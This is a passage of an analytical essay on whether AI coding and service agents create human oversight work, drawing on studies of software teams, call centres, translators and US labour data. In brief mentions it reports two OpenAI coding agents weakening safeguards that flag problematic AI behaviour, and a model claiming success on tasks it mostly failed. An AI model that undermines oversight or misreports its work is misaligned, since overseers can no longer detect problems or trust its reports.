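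## Software development as the fullest test so far

Programmers were among the first office workers to hand whole tasks to agents, and they keep unusually detailed records. A version-control system stores every change to a program, along with who proposed it, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. Researchers can therefore test the claims about need, oversight and employment against records of what people did, without relying on what people recall in surveys.

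### Writing code was about a third of the job

Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, divides software work into three layers. The first, deciding, covers finding out what customers need, planning and writing a specification. The second, executing, is coding and debugging. The third, delivering, covers testing, maintenance, fitting the software into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan thinks executing was "maybe one-third of the work" before agents arrived. Dubach, a blogger, puts writing code at 25 to 35 per cent.

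This limits how much a firm gains from faster coding. If coding takes a share s of developers' time and agents make it k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output per developer is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes up a third of developers' time (s = 1/3), coding ten times as fast raises output by 43 per cent, and instant coding raises it by 50 per cent. A firm that wanted no extra software could cut its developers' hours by at most a third.

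The other two layers could also change. Narayanan says that agents aren't compressing them and that they are arguably expanding. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, names three bottlenecks: deciding what to build, verifying the result and answering for it, and the deep understanding that a person needs to do either. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title about the essay, agrees that understanding is essential but adds that AI now helps with deciding and verifying too. That threatens the need claim more than faster coding does. If agents made coding ten times as fast and also cut the time for deciding and delivering by a quarter, output per developer would rise by 88 per cent instead of 43.

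### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Human time for the task | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
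|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are big gains for seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The figures overstate how much the agents improved if researchers have learned which tasks agents can handle, and understate it if researchers now give them harder work.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents at OpenAI succeeded alone on an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. This fits poorly with the argument, because its supporters expect people to keep work such as watching a process for problems.

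Agents that need help less often don't necessarily need less help overall, because people may give them more tasks. In March, agents failed to finish 77 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and by October that had fallen to 54. If researchers gave them 43 per cent more of these tasks in October, just as many would have needed a person. They may well have done so, since the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 per cent between September and October alone, to $2,400, although OpenAI says that more expensive models could account for some of the increase.

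The figures also leave out some of the work people do. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September report showed that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The report's success charts excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and people may have to spend a good deal of time checking whether the agent succeeded at those.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development". People may also have to watch agents that are competent. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Better coding ability wouldn't prevent that and might make it harder to notice.

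### One company's order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company that makes customer support software told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

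The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. Some of the increase probably had causes other than AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a given developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

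Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. These percentages imply roughly the following counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

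| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, which fits the oversight claim, but they also let through nine times as many as before without any review. The number of pull requests with comments, probably the best sign of careful reading, grew by two-thirds, mostly because more people were reviewing. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving roughly twice as many as before without comment.

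Review by colleagues is only part of the oversight in this company. By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests, which means much of developers' work before submitting one was also oversight, such as instructing the agent and checking its output. The study doesn't measure the time spent on this. But developers' working days barely changed while agents took over most of the writing, so a lot of the time they once spent writing code has probably gone into directing agents.

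Careful review also became slower. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion than comparable ones by the same author. Before the surge, 90 per cent of pull requests with human comments were complete within about 63 hours of the first work on them. The time needed to complete that share peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered, but mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

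Open-source projects, which accept code from the public, can face an even larger volume of submissions. In his essay about his own company, Every, Shipper reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had received 44,469 pull requests by 16 May 2026, including 12,430 since 1 April. Kubernetes, a very popular project for managing software on servers, received 5,200 in all of 2022.

OpenClaw has received about 270 pull requests a day since April. If each took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 45 hours a day, or about eight people working full-time. Shipper cites this volume as a reason experts will have more to do. But the count doesn't show how many of them anyone read, and a volunteer can close a bad pull request at a glance or let a program filter it out.

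### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared successive generations of coding tools using data on about 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Tools that complete a programmer's lines of code raised coding activity by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for users, rose by only 30 per cent.

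Slow human review could explain this gap. If it does, firms would gain a lot by hiring more overseers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find some support for this explanation in data from 718 firms, covering 300 million events such as code changes and calendar entries. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review is the bottleneck keeping gains in coding from fully reaching output.

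Review by colleagues can't explain the whole gap, though. Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study by Demirer and colleagues, gives the increases at different stages for agents that work alongside a programmer:

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Most of the drop occurs before a programmer opens a pull request for a colleague to review. Agents may write longer code for the same job, and programmers may throw much of it away or spend time checking it before they submit anything. That checking is oversight too, but a firm couldn't speed it up by hiring more reviewers. The reviewers' queue and other late stages, such as fitting a change into the rest of the product and distributing it, can directly account only for the smaller drop from 65 to 20 per cent.

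Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily code can replace the human work that follows it. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. To see what this implies, suppose the two start out equally important, so that

releases = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and every quantity starts at 1. If code rises by 180 per cent and human work stays the same, releases rise by 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise them by only 26 per cent. Adding 10 per cent more human work raises releases by 4.5 per cent before the extra code and by 9.5 per cent after it. In this example, AI roughly doubles the percentage gain in releases from extra human work, much as the theory of bottleneck tasks predicts.

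A firm will pay for that work only if the extra software is worth releasing. New apps began arriving faster in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store after mid-2025, and somewhat faster in Google Play. But across the four app markets in the study, the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Most of the additional apps had almost no users. Huxiu suggests this may be because the extra apps are worse or because people have trouble finding and adopting new ones.

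Review probably explains part of the gap between code and releases, while weak demand helps explain why the additional apps haven't led to more use. In consumer apps, faster review might just put more unused products on sale. But many programmers work on software for businesses, where a new feature can be valuable without attracting new users, and it is hard to tell from app store figures how much of that work is still waiting.

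### Code that nobody reads

Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company started sending some pull requests through AI review and approving them automatically. After that, about a third of pull requests had no human review. This is a real test of the need claim as it applies to reading code, because the company kept merging the changes.

Quality did not decline by the study's measures. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After adjusting for how busy programmers were, the study found that they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the AI reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared hadn't been catching many.

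The researchers found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that were reverted fell, though the number of reverts per developer rose by 40 per cent because developers made many more changes. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so they can't rule out that quality suffered. Teams can repair a fault without reverting the original change, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

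Other data look much worse. Hyrax (2026) describes a report on 22,000 developers by the engineering analytics company Faros. Merges without any review rose by 31.3 per cent, median time in review rose more than fivefold, and incidents per pull request rose by 243 per cent. These are vendors' figures from a comparison over time, so they don't show that skipping review caused the incidents. But customers are more likely to notice incidents than reverts, so a company that has stopped reading code should probably track both.

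Firms that don't read the code need another way of knowing that it works, and they can't rely on agents' own reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the problem in only 44 per cent of them, according to an independent test, so its submissions were not reliable evidence of success.

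Tests can catch many of those failures. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, observes that solo developers lean on automated checks to keep up with AI, while teams also use review to build shared knowledge of the code and a sense of ownership. An AI reviewer might find every bug in a change without anyone in the company understanding the change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that understanding is a bottleneck, the company could later struggle to decide what to build next or work out why something broke.

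### What has happened to developers' jobs

In the keynote, Narayanan argues that the data completely contradict the idea that making developers ten times as productive cuts the number needed to a tenth. He points out that programming tools have become far more powerful since the days of machine code, while software employment has grown roughly 10,000-fold. This is strong evidence that demand for software has been elastic over the long run. As with cloth, though, decades of rapid growth don't show when the market will become saturated.

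The company that He and colleagues studied also expanded. Its pull requests rose 3.1-fold in total and 2.1-fold per active developer, so the number of people submitting them must have risen by about half. Some may have been managers who went back to coding, since managers gained the most from adopting AI, but the company doesn't appear to have halved its engineering staff when output per engineer doubled. The study can't show that customers wanted all the extra work, because the company had ordered its engineers to produce more pull requests.

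Chen and Stratton find, using broader evidence, that gains in coding productivity don't pass through fully to employment either, so we shouldn't expect firms to change their headcount in proportion to how much faster people write code.

Layoff notices offer similar evidence, although they are hard to interpret. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its mass-layoff notices for employers to report that AI was involved. Willison quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked the box. Some companies have publicly blamed AI for layoffs, but Narayanan says that every such company he and Kapoor examined was under financial pressure and that AI was a more convenient explanation.

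This is a good reason to distrust announcements about AI layoffs, but an unticked box doesn't prove that AI had no effect. A company may not want to give that reason on an official form. A firm that has to save money may also cut the jobs it thinks agents can cover, in which case both financial pressure and AI contribute to the layoffs. The notices also don't cover jobs that firms never fill. According to payroll research, employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind mainly because firms have hired less, so junior developer jobs could become scarcer without any layoffs.

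In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher, faced with a hypothetical choice, would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If they judged this by how much work the team could do, they must think that agents make each remaining person at least 67 per cent more productive. OpenAI has plenty of research it would like to do, but a firm with a fixed list of software to build might use the same gain to employ fewer people.

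The cost of running agents also matters, because the higher it is relative to wages, the harder it is for growth in demand to protect jobs. At the company with the output target, spending on Claude Code, its main coding agent, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, wages are still about 95 per cent of the combined cost. At that share, by the condition set out earlier, small savings in human time increase total hours if the price elasticity of demand is above roughly 1.06. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. If the researcher costs as much as the agents, the elasticity has to exceed 2. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, but other firms must pay for the models they use.

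### Why other work may turn out differently

In software, the claim that agents need human oversight still holds for the job as a whole, but some tasks now need much less of it, partly because software is easy to test. A programmer can run the same program thousands of times before customers see it, and version control makes it easy to restore the old version afterwards. A lawyer can't try out a contract on a thousand disputes, and can't revert it once both sides have signed. Agents may therefore need human checks for longer in law than in software. But expensive checks also give firms a reason not to use agents, so the hours spent overseeing them could still be small.

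The oversight claim has done well in software because the volume of agent work grew by more than enough to offset the fall in the share people reviewed. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviews would have declined if total pull requests had grown by less than about 31 per cent. Many other kinds of work have less room to grow. An accountant's clients don't need three times as many tax returns because agents make them cheaper, though they might pay for more advice. On the other hand, no general law requires a person to read every change to a program, but where a professional has to sign each result, as in radiology, an employer can't leave a third of the work unreviewed.

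Software is also a favourable test of the employment claim. Most companies have a list of features they would build if they had time, so they can easily use extra capacity, though customers don't always notice the result. The firm with the output target was keener on AI than most and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on coding tools. Even there, the gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect could not be distinguished from zero. An insurer with decades-old systems and a steady number of claims would probably gain less from the same agents at first. Even if they later became as productive there, the insurer would have fewer uses for the time they saved.

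## Customer service, translation and the wider labour market

Customer service is a harder test of the argument than software. Software companies can usually find a use for the extra capacity that agents give them, but few companies want more customer calls to answer. Translation is also a hard test, because many translators now spend their time correcting machine translations.

### Call centres

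In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the Federal Reserve that some kinds of jobs were "totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as the clearest example. According to Human Resources Director's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Altman had changed his tone within a year.

Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show lower employment than a year earlier.

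The decline started in high-income countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT came out, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general slump in office jobs therefore can't explain the change there, though better websites and apps might have reduced calls without AI.

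If automation created a lot of oversight work, former call centre staff would be natural candidates, since they know what customers ask and where answers go wrong, but few seem to get such jobs. Of those in middle-income countries who move to other work, only 10.8 per cent go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

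The call-centre industry in the Philippines, which serves companies all over the world, looks healthier. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites the industry's own figures, which show that contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4 per cent, to reach 1.68 million. But Ammachchi (2026) points out in *The Philippine Paradox* that job growth is slowing while revenue keeps rising.

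The worldwide decline and the Philippine growth can both be real. Suppose an American company closes a call centre with 1,000 staff, gives half of the calls to an AI system and sends the other half to Manila. Employment falls by 500 worldwide and rises by 500 in the Philippines. AI may also encourage companies to move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Fortune also cites research that found an early AI tool for translating eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent.

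The number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen from 2.86 million in 2023 to 2.75 million, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Payroll data charted by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, show the losses falling on young workers. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that pay growth has stagnated since May 2025. Harder calls may have made experienced staff more valuable, but employers don't seem to be paying them much more.

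Some companies have cut staff too early. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, but dropped the plan in 2025. Its staff union had said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to deal with them.

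These cases show that the companies misjudged what AI could do and support the need claim in a loose sense. But Klarna recruited people to talk to customers, which the AI did badly, rather than to supervise the AI. If the next version does that work well, nothing in either case suggests that the companies would still need as many people.

Demand may not grow enough to help either. *Where will call center workers go* says a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10 and predicts that an AI agent will reduce that to pennies. It argues that "there really is a lump of calls to answer", contrary to the usual objection that the amount of work isn't fixed. This is probably slightly overstated, since companies now hide their phone numbers to avoid paying for calls and might stop if calls were nearly free. Still, cheaper help wouldn't give customers more problems with their broadband, which limits how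 much the number of calls can grow.

Oversight might replace only a little of the working time lost to automation. Suppose the staff of a call centre take 100 calls of six minutes each, or ten hours in total. If an AI agent starts to handle 40 of those calls alone, people spend six hours on the remaining 60, and a supervisor spends 12 minutes listening to one in 20 of the agent's calls. Oversight has risen from zero, but the centre has lost four hours of other work. Leaving aside time spent maintaining the agent, the number of calls would have to rise by 61 per cent to bring the total back to ten hours.

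### Translators and the price of correction

Translation agencies have turned a creative job into an oversight job on a large scale. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that many agencies have stopped paying freelancers to translate subtitles from scratch. Software now produces a first version, and the agency pays a freelancer to check and correct it, which the industry calls machine translation post-editing.

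Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had roughly halved their per-word rates.

Whether this is a pay cut depends on how fast people can do the work. Suppose it takes six hours to translate the subtitles of a 30-minute episode from scratch.

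| Work on the episode | Pay | Hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | $150 | 6 | $25 |
| Correcting, very quickly | $45 | 1.8 | $25 |
| Correcting, twice as fast as translating | $45 | 3 | $15 |
| Correcting, as slowly as translating | $45 | 6 | $7.50 |

To earn the same hourly pay, a translator has to correct machine translations more than three times as fast as they used to translate. Translators interviewed by the Financial Times found this hard to do without lowering their standards. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, said thorough checking was two or three times harder than translating, because he has to read the original and the machine's version side by side.

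In the third row, oversight rises from zero to three hours per episode. The agency would need to order twice as many episodes to keep its translators working the same hours, and 3.3 times as many to pay them the same total. The need and oversight claims both hold here, but the people doing the oversight are much worse off.

Programmers and translators have probably fared differently because machines took over different parts of their jobs. Programmers do less typing but still make the decisions, at least for now, while translators lost the work of deciding how to convey a meaning in another language. Many experienced translators refuse post-editing, according to the Financial Times, and less skilled people have replaced them. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this fall in pay when machines take over the expert tasks. It also predicts that employment will rise as more people qualify for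 the work, but employment doesn't seem to have risen, so demand for translators' work must have fallen as well.

The Financial Times finds that translators' share of American employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, and that their typical wage is consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures leave out freelancers, who may have done worse. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

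In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, a September 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith calls translators perhaps the most impressive example of a job surviving AI, because there are about as many of them as in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's report that the number of translators fell markedly in the past five years, and the two may be using different surveys. Smith's post gives only the number of translators, and a stable number would be consistent with the fall in their pay.

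Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of automation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, at Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in places where people used the app more. Such places might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how much people use machine translation but has no other effect on translators' jobs. That analysis supported the result.

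*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studies the sudden improvement in Google's translation service when it switched to neural networks, one language after another, in 2016 and 2017. The improvement reduced the number of jobs that clients on a large online labour market gave to human translators, both in total and for individual translators. The effect was stronger for analytical texts than for those with cultural or emotional content. That fits an earlier Understanding AI article, *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, in which translators of video games and outdoor sports material relied on knowledge of a particular culture that the software lacked.

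Higher spending on translation didn't save these jobs. In a summary for Convoco, Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a rise of 10 per cent, while consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent. Customers probably got far more translated text for their money, but they spent slightly less in real terms, and some of that spending now went to software.

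Human correction may prove temporary. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping it because they are satisfied with the machine's output. An occasional odd sentence does little harm on a hotel's website or in a product listing, so even a cheap check may not be worth paying for.

### Looking for oversight in surveys and job adverts

Most people who oversee AI do it as part of another job, so they are harder to count than call centre agents or translators. The most direct evidence is still the survey by the workplace AI company Glean, in which workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting". Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides this into 2.3 hours giving AI context, 2.2 hours supervising its output, 1.7 hours fixing mistakes and a small remainder for other tasks.

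That is about 16 per cent of a 40-hour week. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) puts it at 37 per cent of the time people spend on AI, slightly more than the 36 per cent they spend using AI to produce work.

These are people's own estimates from December 2025 and January 2026, and the largest item is the one Glean says its software reduces by giving AI access to a firm's information. A single survey also can't show whether oversight is growing. If the same people reported four hours next year, it could be because AI needed less help or because they had stopped checking it.

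Some evidence suggests that people check less as they use AI more. In Glean's survey, 82 per cent of those who spend at least half their working time with AI admitted to at least one careless habit, compared with 50 per cent of light users. The habits include using unapproved tools, so this overstates how much work goes out unread. But 41 per cent of workers said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain, and 12 per cent said they pass on output they believe is wrong.

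Job adverts also provide some evidence of demand for oversight, though they mostly measure demand for a broader set of skills. Mäkelä and Stephany (2025), in *Complement or substitute?*, studied nearly 12 million American vacancies from 2018 to 2023. Jobs that required AI skills were nearly twice as likely as others to require qualities such as resilience or analytical thinking. When demand for AI roles in an industry doubled, demand for these complementary skills rose by 5 per cent, even in jobs unrelated to AI. Demand for skills that AI can replace, including translation and customer service, fell modestly. They estimate that the rise in demand for complementary skills was up to 1.7 times as large as the fall in demand for replaceable ones.

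This supports the idea that AI makes some human skills more valuable, but it is only weak evidence about oversight, because an employer who asks for teamwork isn't necessarily hiring someone to check a machine. The comparison may also depend on how the researchers drew up their lists, which contain 71 complementary skills and only 18 replaceable ones. The data end in 2023, before companies used agents on any significant scale.

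Smith cites more recent figures on job titles from *The Economist*. According to LinkedIn's data, postings for AI engineers, directors of AI and heads of AI have roughly doubled since 2023–24. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, estimates that about 1 per cent of professional jobs are now "AI jobs". Many of these jobs involve building AI systems, so full-time overseers must make up a smaller share.

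If both this estimate and Glean's are roughly right, most oversight happens inside ordinary jobs and very little of it has become a separate occupation, so counting only job titles would miss most of it. A firm can also cut the few hours a week that an accountant or marketer spends on oversight without changing anyone's job title, and outsiders won't notice.

### The American labour market in late 2026

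Overall employment has been weak but hasn't collapsed. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The American workforce is about 170 million, so if those million people were still looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6 per cent. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent.

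Economists disagree about how bad this is. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", because almost everyone who wants a job already has one and employers are competing for a shrinking pool of workers. But pay would normally rise faster than prices in a shortage like that.

Employers have officially attributed few of the lost jobs to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Like New York's layoff notices, the count depends on what employers choose to say about AI and leaves out jobs they never filled.

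Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a much larger gap. It reports that employment in office-based sectors has been falling for more than three years, and that these sectors would have 2.3 million more workers if hiring had continued as it did from 2010 to 2019. Some of the decline is a correction after companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The 2010s were also an unusually long expansion, so they set a high baseline.

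Labour's share of national income has also fallen. Pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the *International Business Times* reported in December 2026, and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Pay can rise even as labour's share falls. If the share slipped from 51 to 49.6 per cent while real income grew by 5 per cent, workers' total real pay would rise by about 2 per cent. But if human oversight were the scarce input that limited the value of everything AI produced, we would expect more of the gains to go to the people who provide that oversight.

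### Two hopeful readings

Smith thinks the most likely explanation for stable employment is that AI creates about as much work as it destroys. He points out that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job is near its record, even though tariffs and the war with Iran should have hurt hiring. In a Census Bureau survey, most companies said AI hadn't changed how many people they employ, and among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. Smith also cites Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who find that companies hire more people, including at entry level, when they adopt more AI.

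Of the firms that use AI, 44 per cent also told the Census Bureau that it supplemented work an employee already did, 10 per cent that it did a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent that it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Smith concludes that new tasks are at least keeping up with lost ones. But these are shares of firms, as he acknowledges, so a shop that adds one person counts as much as a bank that cuts a thousand. The AI may also do some of the new tasks by itself.

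Smith's comparison of gains and losses is also weak because it measures them differently. He quotes *The Economist*'s estimate that AI has created around a million American jobs, well above the 200,000 or so layoffs attributed to it. Much of the first figure comes from comparing employment with its earlier trend, while the second counts only layoffs that a company blamed on AI. If the losses were also measured against a trend, they might include part of the 2.3 million missing office jobs. *The Economist* does say that the gains appear to more than offset weaker hiring in many back-office roles, but that is harder to establish than it looks from the two headline figures.

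Not many of the new jobs involve oversight either. About 320,000 of them are in five industries that build and equip data centres, such as electrical contracting. Electricians who wire data centres have work because of AI, but they don't check its output.

Smith predicts that people will always have jobs "keeping AI agents on track", because he expects that AI will have to act much more independently before it can replace whole jobs, and that this will make it less reliable from a human point of view. He gives a reason for the need claim but doesn't say how many people those jobs would employ. A commenter on the post adds that a system which is right 90 per cent of the time and works a hundred times faster is a manager's nightmare, because somebody has to review all the mistakes. Such a manager might hire reviewers, but might just as well decide not to use the system.

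Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* offers a different explanation, drawn from *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. They argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to do together. AI can therefore take over one task, such as reading a radiologist's scans, without taking over the job. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, sums up the book's advice as choosing the messiest work rather than the hardest.

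The book's argument explains well why occupations rarely disappear, but it explains less about how many people work in them or what they earn. Translators still exist, but agencies have split up their work, which once combined reading, interpreting and writing. Call centres still need people for the messy calls, but fewer than before. The argument is also mainly about work that AI can't do, so even if it is right, people may keep their jobs without spending much time overseeing AI.

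### Why stable employment doesn't settle the question

Several quite different economies would produce the same employment figures. One might have 1,000 workers, 200 of them in office jobs that AI could affect.

| What happens | People in exposed jobs | Working time spent on oversight, in full-time jobs | People in other jobs | Total employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms make little use of agents | 200 | 2 | 800 | 1,000 |
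| Healthcare or data-centre building grows | 150 | 10 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Oversight replaces the automated work | 200 | 50 | 800 | 1,000 |

The argument holds fully only in the last row. In the second row, people lose their jobs to automation and new oversight jobs replace only a small part of those lost, but other employers hire enough people to hide the loss.

Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis which finds that AI use at work falls short of what the industry claims. Chicago Booth Review reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Both can be true, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email once a week counts as a user but has automated almost nothing.

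November's job figures look more like the second row. Private employers added only 6,000 jobs overall, while healthcare added 17,000, manufacturing 13,000 and construction 8,000. Rainey attributes manufacturing's growth partly to investment in AI. One month of data is weak evidence, but none of these gains came from people checking the work of agents. Building work is also shorter-lived than oversight, because most of the builders leave when a data centre is finished, and companies could suddenly cut their spending on new ones.

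The last row describes some software companies fairly well. Call centres and translation look more like the second row, with people in those occupations losing work or pay while employment grows elsewhere.

Likewise, if payrolls fell sharply next year, the cause might be high interest rates or the end of the data-centre boom, and agents might need as much supervision as ever. Brookings' researchers have been careful about both good and bad news. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* adds "for now" to its title, and *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. A June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, cited by The Straits Times, also found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment.

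Better evidence would have to come from data on how people spend their time. Employment statistics sort people by occupation, so they still count a lawyer who spends every afternoon checking contracts drafted by an AI agent as a lawyer. Researchers would need to ask the same workers, year after year, how many hours they spend directing and checking AI, and how much work the AI does in that time.

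## Whether the argument survives AI that is better than people at every task

Most people who oversee agents today do work that AI does badly, so one objection is that their work will last only until AI improves. In the earlier three-task example, the person's contribution shrank towards zero once the machine caught up on the third task. Supporters of the argument reply that somebody will always have to set the goal, that people will keep a comparative advantage in some kind of work, and that customers will sometimes prefer a person even when a machine is better. Each reply has some merit, but none is enough to defend all three of the need, oversight and employment claims.

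### Somebody has to set the goal

In his essay for Every, Shipper accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any work people can do, may arrive. His test for AGI is whether it makes economic sense to keep an agent running all the time, since such an agent would have to learn continuously and keep choosing new problems. He argues that even this agent would be pursuing a goal a person gave it. A toddler, by contrast, is worse than a language model at almost every useful task but wants things for itself, such as to see what happens to a balloon in front of a fan. Shipper expects this difference to last because AI companies are spending billions on agents that carry out other people's wishes.

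Shipper's evidence includes a test that Every built from one of its own broken programs. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best attempt to rewrite the program, while senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. Shipper expects models to catch up within a year. But the prompt already specified that the program needed a complete rewrite and roughly where the trouble was. Shipper thinks the model would have scored close to zero if the prompt had only requested a fix for the recurring errors. Even when a model can do the rewrite, somebody still has to decide whether a rewrite is a good idea.

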